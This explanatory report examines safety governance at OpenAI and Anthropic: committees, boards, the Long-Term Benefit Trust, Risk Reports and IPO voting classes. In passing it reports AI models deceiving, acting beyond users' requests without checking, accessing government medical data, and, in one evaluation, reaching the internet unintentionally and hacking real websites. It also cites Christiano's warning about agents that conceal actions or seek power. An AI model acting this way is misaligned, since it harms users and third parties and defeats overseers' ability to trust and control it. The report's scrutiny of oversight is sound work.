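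He then pointed out that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for results. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power or conceal what it had done if that brought more reward. Christiano thought the recent incidents suggested that this danger was no longer just theoretical. Very rapid progress would make the danger worse, because developers would have less time to solve a harder problem.

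He concluded that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination, but that companies could do a good deal on their own by slowing development when necessary and sharing evidence about risks and safeguards. He joined because he believed that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he hoped to contribute expertise to the SSC. He also wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

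Christiano wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI, and every other AI developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, neither his appointment nor his report that his new colleagues take the dangers seriously is reason for outsiders to be reassured. They can check whether OpenAI delays a model and, to some extent, whether independent testers confirm its results, but not what happens in a confidential committee meeting.

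### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Jain, the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Jackson, it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

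The published accounts do not show whether the SSC, management or both withheld the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to "OpenAI". Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", but he is contrasting the company with government regulators and does not mention the SSC.

Management could have decided alone. Under OpenAI's ordinary procedure, the chief executive or a designee decides on launches, and the company had already committed to a "very high standard" of alignment for a model with Astra's cyber capabilities. Poor results on alignment tests would be enough to stop the launch, even if no director objected. Jain was also the obvious person to explain such a decision, since the research leaders on catastrophic risks report to her.

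The committee could equally have insisted on the withdrawal. The SSC can halt a release even if the framework would allow it, and Kolter had told O'Brien in 2025 that its concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Christiano had joined less than three weeks earlier with a warning about agents that hide what they are doing. The timing suggests that the committee played a role but does not prove it. Managers may also have withdrawn the model after hard questions at a committee briefing, before any formal power was needed. Boards often influence managers in this way, and there is seldom a public record of it.

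OpenAI gave up a launch shortly before its annual developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Knowing who made that decision would help predict what the company will do next time, though it may not matter to someone who judges companies only by their behavior. If executives withheld the model because they thought it was right, their successors could decide differently, or a more dangerous competitor could change their minds. If a committee had overruled them, that would be better evidence that OpenAI's governance structure restrains the company.

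Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but he objects to a private company making it at all. He points out that having the best model on the market is financially rewarding, and that OpenAI apparently failed for weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. An independent safety committee is meant to help answer such objections, but it can't do much to reassure critics who can't tell when it has acted.

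OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. About seven weeks later, in November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model may be a retrained relative of the one OpenAI withheld, though that is an inference from the company's earlier plan. The SSC's part in judging the new model safe enough is unknown. It would be especially useful to know, because a power to delay a model until the company has dealt with a concern depends heavily on who decides when it has done so.

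### Whether the committee has the final say

O'Brien describes the SSC as a panel with the authority to halt a release if it finds a system unsafe. Kolter, its chair, spoke of a weaker power in the same article, saying that the committee could "request delays" until OpenAI had put particular safeguards in place. He may only have been describing how the committee normally works, because the terms OpenAI had agreed with Delaware a few days earlier do let the committee require a halt.

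Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He may have commented on the 2026 incidents or GPT-6.1 Astra, but no such statement has been widely reported. It is therefore unclear how often the committee intervenes, if at all.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. He thought OpenAI's commitments could be a "really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could be just words on paper. A year later, the public evidence still doesn't show which they are.

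There are good reasons to keep the SSC's discussions private. Staff may speak more freely about a model's weaknesses if they don't expect the press to quote them, and details of a security flaw could help attackers. Neither reason applies to a yearly count of the releases the SSC reviewed, delayed or halted.

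## Anthropic: what its safety policy requires of the board and the trust

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) normally decide whether to go ahead with a model. They then tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects a majority of its board. The board and the LTBT have to approve the company's reasoning only when it depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

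### From draft to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out its view of the dangers. Each report covers every model that customers can use, and any model in internal use that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The internal models covered include any that carry out large-scale research autonomously.

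Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about developing or deploying its models. Once they have approved the report, they must promptly send it, their decisions and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT.

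The RSO, a single employee, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it, checks major contracts against it and handles reports that someone has broken it. Several of the board's rights exist to keep the RSO in check.

Risk Reports are due at set intervals rather than at each model release, so directors may receive one long after a launch. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly. The policy doesn't require anyone to send these analyses to the board or the LTBT, either before or after the model is in use, though directors can read them once they are published.

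Anthropic promises to brief the LTBT regularly on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses, so trustees should get news between reports. It makes no such promise to the board, perhaps because it assumes that directors will hear about these things at their ordinary meetings.

### When both bodies must approve

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and its safeguards don't remove the danger. Two competitors already sell similar models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's executives could argue that withholding the model would protect hardly anyone, because terrorists would use a competitor's instead. This reasoning, called marginal risk analysis, may be correct, but every developer can use it at the same time, and then none of them holds back. It also relies on claims about competitors' models that a director would find hard to check.

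If marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the approval of two executives. This is the only point in the policy where the trustees vote on Anthropic's case for proceeding.

The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is "major". The RSO presumably does, since the RSO makes judgment calls on what the policy means. The RSO, one of the two people whose authority the exception limits, would then also decide when it applies.

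Anthropic avoided this problem in the same document's rule on redactions. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted", which can make an outside review compulsory, if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks it is. Anthropic could have let directors and trustees invoke the marginal-risk exception in the same way. Under the current policy, they can object that an ordinary report relied heavily on comparisons with competitors, but only after the executives have decided and perhaps acted.

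A report can also include a long marginal risk analysis without giving directors and trustees a vote. When Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it defends its decision "based partly" on marginal risk, the report must compare its abilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. "Partly" is a lower bar than "major", the standard for a vote.

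The policy seems to bar Anthropic from going ahead if the board or the LTBT refuses approval, but it contains no procedure for a refusal. The vote is on a report, and customers may have been using some of the models it covers for months. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have to withdraw those models, stop using them internally or only postpone its next step. Executives might also rewrite the report so that it relied less on competitors, then argue that they no longer needed a vote.

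The board could enforce its refusal, because it can give the chief executive orders. The trustees have no such authority over the company's operations. They appoint directors, and Anthropic describes the rest of their role as advising the board and the company's leadership on critical decisions. If the company ignored the trustees' refusal, their main recourse would be to choose different directors.

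The board could remove the trustees' vote from the policy. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, the board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing it, and a new version can take effect the day the company publishes it. However, directors would have to make the change publicly, and it would weaken the trust that chose most of them.

### Reviewers, complaints and changes to the policy

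The policy divides its other powers between the two bodies.

| Matter | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after the executives approve it | Receives it after the executives approve it |
| Risk Report in which marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Must approve | Must approve |
| Developments between reports | No briefings promised | Regular briefings |
| Requesting an outside review | No stated power | Can require one, public or private |
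| Choosing the outside reviewers | Consulted | Must approve |
| Reports that staff have broken the policy | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No stated role |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve | Consulted |

Outside reviewers could give directors and trustees an assessment of the evidence independent of management's. The reviewers receive the full Risk Report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and comment on its reasoning and the passages the company removed from the public version. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers must keep trade secrets but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

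Reviewers' comments will often arrive too late to inform a decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the LTBT, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the executives have normally decided. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and may eventually require this. Having the review in time would help most when the two bodies have to vote, since without it they might judge claims about competitors on management's evidence alone.

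A full outside review is required only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is automating the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In all other cases, the LTBT must request a review to guarantee one.

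The board has the larger role when staff suspect that the company has broken its own policy. Employees can raise their suspicions anonymously with the RSO or with at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If a complaint concerns the RSO, employees must be able to send it to at least one director. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares responsibility for the main decisions.

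The board hears about these reports every quarter, including those that investigators did not substantiate, so directors also learn about cases that management dismissed. Anthropic must tell the board promptly about any confirmed case that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an updated procedure with more ways to report, including informal questions from employees who aren't sure whether anyone has broken a rule.

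Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so employees are well placed to notice problems. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in the policy to share the complete report with all staff who had regular security clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions because, Anthropic said, some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

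About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Directors couldn't learn from this review whether a decision was wise, and the policy doesn't specify who receives the results.

### How the powers changed from 2023 to 2026

Under version 1.0 of the policy, from September 2023, the board approved the company's safety tests in advance, and Anthropic promised to share the results promptly with directors and trustees. Version 2.0 ended the advance approval in October 2024 because the most accurate tests changed too often for directors to keep up. This was probably a small loss, since few directors could have judged the details of a test.

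The second version also introduced reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the RSO made the release decisions, but up to and including version 2.2 (May 2025), they had to share these reports with the board and the LTBT before releasing a model. Neither body had a veto, but directors could raise concerns with the chief executive before the release.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, replaced those documents with the periodic Risk Report, which the board and the trust receive after the executives have approved it. It also gave them a vote when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision. Such decisions are unusual, and the two bodies no longer get early notice of ordinary ones, so they are worse off than under version 2.2 if the exception never applies.

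The trustees regained some authority two months later. Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave them the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and made their briefings mandatory. It included no comparable changes for the board.

The rewrite also changed what directors could hold management to. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes version 3.0 as a substantial update. The original policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A director without technical training could enforce this commitment by asking whether the safeguards were ready. Under version 3.0, the director has to weigh a long argument about whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks.

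GovAI also points out that such frameworks have become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's choices may therefore influence what lawmakers expect of other companies' internal governance.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid. It now publishes both the measures it plans to take whatever others do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone.

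Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. But the policy gives directors and trustees no role in judging whether these conditions apply.

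Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was cautiously hopeful about OpenAI's committee, criticized the rewrite. He accused Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. His reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out a strategy of showing that a company can build AI responsibly and so raising standards across the industry. Amodei argued that this strategy works much better for a company at the frontier.

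His argument has some force, since a company that falls far behind may have little influence on its competitors. But it is close to the reasoning that the board and the LTBT are supposed to examine when marginal risk analysis plays a major role. The directors accepted a general version of that reasoning when they approved the rewrite, before it had been tested on any particular model.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

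Anthropic published the first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models as of July 15. One was "Model 2", an internal system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's top model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents but wasn't slowing development broadly.

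The marginal-risk exception probably didn't apply. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the company's report covers both absolute and marginal risk, but a company that rates the absolute risk as low has little need to argue that its competitors are just as dangerous. If the exception didn't apply, the chief executive and the RSO could approve the report by themselves. Mowshowitz's commentary on the report's introduction, where Anthropic describes changes in governance, mentions no vote by the board or the LTBT.

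Mowshowitz was inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". He doubted that any of these levels had a strict definition and thought the final rating was bound to depend partly on impressions. Executives who approve a "low" rating also make a board vote less likely, so they have some influence over the exception before anyone asks whether marginal risk played a "major" role.

Anthropic can correct an earlier report in a later one, but only after directors have relied on the earlier one. According to Mowshowitz, the August report retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". He also questioned whether the company would notice serious misbehavior in time. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three of those cases led to the hacking of real websites. Anthropic discovered this when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI,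 so no reporting rule could have helped its directors before then.

Directors may also have learned late about the use of Model 2. Anthropic reviewed the model before using it widely inside the company and first tried it in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed this but noted that the review was much shorter than a full assessment and mostly consisted of discussions among senior people with a stake in the matter. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. The policy gives the board no role in decisions about internal use, so the Risk Report may have been the directors' first full account of a decision the company had already carried out.

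### What the outside reviewers could see

The LTBT had not used its new power to request an outside review when Anthropic published the August report, but Anthropic arranged for METR to examine two sections. Mowshowitz thought the LTBT should at least request a review next time.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A veto goes well beyond the trade-secret protection that the policy allows, so this was not the full outside review that the policy describes. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

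The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI will automate AI research. It drew on much more evidence than the first, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

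The threshold in METR's finding is the same one that makes a model "highly capable" and can make a full outside review compulsory. That rule takes effect only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so METR's opinion doesn't trigger it. The trustees can ask for a review at any time, even if Anthropic hasn't reached that conclusion.

By November, Anthropic was closer to METR's view. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

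Readers outside the company can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the second review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on the redacted material. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment without seeing that evidence.

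METR published its two reviews on October 20 and November 5, both more than two months after the Risk Report. A director who waited for them would have had only management's account for most of that time. Late reviews can still lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research and included an updated version because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

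### Moving the thresholds

Mowshowitz admits that he was wrong to be skeptical of Risk Reports, because the August one disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself. His main complaint about the policy is that the company keeps changing the thresholds. He expects that Anthropic, or any other leading developer, would modify a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. He also expects that the company would respond to an obvious danger that its definitions had missed. He doesn't object to every loosening of a threshold, but he wants much stronger reasons for it, especially when a model is about to reach the limit.

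Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. After the first, it revised the threshold for automated research twice and the one for new biological and chemical weapons once. Mowshowitz considers the new weapons threshold too narrow because it covers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways AI might help.

The July revision clarified the threshold that METR later thought Anthropic might have crossed. A constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might well continue without speeding up. The distinction is reasonable, but it took effect only a week before the date on which the August report assessed the models.

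The directors had more power over this change than over the report itself. The policy requires the board to approve every revision, so they could have rejected the new definition or asked Anthropic to delay it until after the August report.

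## Anthropic: who chooses the board

Anthropic's board can reject a change to the safety policy or order the chief executive to hold back a model, so whoever chooses the directors has an indirect say in both decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the right to elect most of the directors. Under the plan Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, its founders will elect the rest, and ordinary shareholders will normally elect none. In early October, however, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, as it had been since May, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

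### Why Anthropic created the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that the usual ways of holding directors accountable all push them to put investors' financial interests first. But AI could do enormous harm to people who, unlike customers and suppliers, have no contract with the developer and no way to bargain with it over that harm.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can weigh those people's interests, but those people cannot hold its directors to account. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", with power over directors and no financial stake. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and concentrate on extreme risks. For instance, they could make sure that executives had reason to test models for catastrophic dangers before trying to be first to market.

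The LTBT is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so it exists to pursue a goal rather than to hold property for particular people. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. The company redesigned it before it was due to choose its first director in 2023. That year Anthropic created Class T stock, which let the trust elect and remove directors. The trust could choose a few directors at first and more as time passed and the company raised money, up to a majority within four years. Investors in that year's funding round and later ones got a board seat of their own.

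The trust also receives notice of certain major actions. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Notice gives the trustees time to ask the trust-elected directors to intervene, but it does not give them a veto.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Neil "Buddy" Shah is the only one of those five still serving. The others were Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures.

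| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defense and technology | Since October 2026 |
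| Vacant | Last held by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |

Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when it announced Bernanke's appointment, but their independence has limits. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has at least some say in who oversees it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who might later want a senior job there has a personal interest in good relations with management, even without equity.

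None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety. Christiano did, but he has left the trust and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Stubbs uses AI in his research and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce results obtained with it, which is a different subject from AI safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

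The trustees' tasks require different kinds of expertise. A former central banker may be an excellent judge of who should sit on a board, but the trustees also vote on certain Risk Reports, which requires them to judge technical arguments. For that, they will probably rely on outside reviewers or Anthropic's staff.

### Seven directors and a tie-break

Before the offering, three groups elected Anthropic's board. The description by loops, from October 7, 2026, gives this distribution:

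| Elected by | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Preferred shareholders, who invested in funding rounds | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| LTBT | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

The seat has been vacant since May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had appointed in 2024, resigned. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, had joined on April 14, so the trust's four seats seem to have all been full for only a few weeks since Anthropic began building the structure in 2021.

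The board has six directors, and if they split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks the tie. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the other three wanted to release it, the release would go ahead. The rule doesn't apply if he has a conflict of interest, so he might not be able to break a tie over his own dismissal.

Directors don't have to vote in blocs. Hastings, Liddell or Narasimhan could side with management, and Razavi could side with those three. The trust can also end the problem at any time by filling the seat. But it has been slow before. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an earlier LessWrong post, complained that the trust had not replaced another departed director.

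### What the share-offering filing changes

Anthropic filed its plan for an initial public offering on October 26, and in mid-November it still intended to sell the shares that month. The plan has five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes who gets each class.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
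|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

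*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders' company would together be able to elect every director. Investors would therefore lose the guarantee of a board seat that Anthropic gave them in 2023, although the founders could keep Razavi on the board.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the proposed charter imposes additional approval requirements on one of the trust's seats. If the board stays at seven and somebody outside the trust must give that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority. They could still refuse to elect anyone they disliked, but leaving the seat empty would again risk a tied board.

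Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because an independent trust elects most of its board. Such companies are exempt from the rule requiring an independent nominating committee, which is meant to keep executives from choosing directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She also chairs the board. The trust still has the final say on the board seats it elects, and Hastings serves as lead independent director.

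### Why public shareholders can't outvote the founders

The founders' single Class F share always has 50.1% of the total votes, because its votes increase with the number of Class A shares.

If there were 10 billion Class A shares with one vote each, the founders' Class F share would have about 10.04 billion votes. The founders would therefore outvote the Class A holders by about 40 million votes even if every one of them opposed the founders. If Anthropic later sold another 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would rise to about 20.08 billion votes, and the founders would still win.

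The public's chances are even lower than that, because the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. In the example with 10 billion shares, they would have roughly 11.7 billion votes against 8.3 billion for everyone else. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable agreements, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally won't affect the outcome of a vote or an election "regardless of how they vote".

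These voting percentages apply to general matters, such as shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside the trust's seats. The Class F share has no vote on the trust's own directors. The founders can't simply use their 50.1% to replace Hastings, and the trustees can't remove Dario Amodei from a seat that the founders fill.

The share belongs to the seven founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how it votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. A proposal that won 60% of Class A votes would then get 60% of the share's votes too, and pass. Public shareholders could win this way, but only because the founders were divided.

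Founder control ends when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. If only three remained, two of them could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote.

Even then, public shareholders would not take over, because the trust's share has no expiry date and the trustees would still elect most directors. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of directors would be up for election each year. Companies once adopted staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since given them up.

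### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

In 2023, Anthropic described three ways to change the trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the board or with the other stockholders. Under a "failsafe", sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, presents the failsafe as a protection for stockholders. The required majority rises over time because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as the stakes grew.

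The current size of that majority is harder to determine. Anthropic gave no percentage in 2023, and the cover page of its share-offering document describes what each class of stock votes on but not how to amend or dissolve the trust. The charter in force before the offering contained no override. According to loops, converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Any means of overriding the trustees would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as Exhibit 99.1.

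Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the LTBT. The share counts make this plausible but don't prove it. The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic set up for charitable giving, holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so the total is about 17 billion. The seven founders' 1.7 billion Class A shares would then add roughly five to seven percentage points to their 50.1%. They could pass anything that needs a simple majority but would be well short of two-thirds.

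That estimate also assumes that the Class F share counts toward an override. The share may not count, since the trust agreement excludes it in determining which outside shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust.

The employees' Class E shares could supply the votes the founders lack. These shares vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections", which may well include changes to the trust. If the employees vote as a separate class, they could also block the founders from dismantling the trust. The amendment clause in the trust agreement would specify which votes count and how many are needed.

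If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is well protected against public investors but poorly against the people who build the models. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign when they and the chief executive defeated the board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees might only have to vote. They would also give up some of that power by leaving, since Rijo reports that anyone who joins a competitor loses their Class E stock.

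OpenAI's nonprofit parent is formally more secure than Anthropic's trust, since only the parent's own board can give up its power over the business's directors. However, nobody at OpenAI can easily correct the parent if it goes wrong. Anthropic called its trust an experiment in 2023 and wanted a way to repair mistakes, which is a fair reason for some kind of override. But if the founders and their employees could use the override together, they could use it in the very dispute where the trustees most needed to stand firm.

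### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but the company's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no role. Its members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The trust, rather than the founders, elected both men to the board.

Sharma writes that the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. He also writes in the filing that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, analyzes before each launch whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use.

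Neither Sharma nor Reuters reports that the committee can halt a release itself. Based on the public evidence, it resembles an ordinary oversight committee more than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It has two members and little technical depth. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee includes two, Kolter and Christiano. Narasimhan has long experience in medicine, an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them.

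### A legal backstop, and doubts about its strength

The argument for the trust is strongest when safety costs a lot of money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A public benefit corporation's directors can refuse such an offer, and at Anthropic they know that disappointed investors can't vote them out for it.

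The same would apply to directors who delayed a profitable model. The trust preserves that freedom for longer than the founders' good intentions could, because the Class T stock remains after the founders have gone. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that stock, Anthropic's charter would still require directors to follow its public-benefit provisions.

But freedom from shareholders doesn't compel directors to choose safety. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements leave the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask how a 90-day delay would affect cash, contracts and executives' pay. Anthropic could probably survive such a delay.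 Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, although he also counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

For three years, outsiders couldn't check whether the trust had the powers Anthropic advertised. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 LessWrong post, warned that the unpublished trust agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power, even if nobody intended that. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

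Anthropic answered much of this criticism four days later by filing the agreement. The pre-offering charter also refers to a separate "Voting Agreement", which loops worried might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but no document with that name, so it may still be unclear whether the trust has such an obligation.

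Outside shareholders can read the trust agreement, but Sharma found that they can go to court over its terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, such a stake would cost around $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties an outsider would be most likely to complain about.

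The Journal also wrote that the trust could block important decisions. It can block the Risk Reports on which it has a vote, but Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

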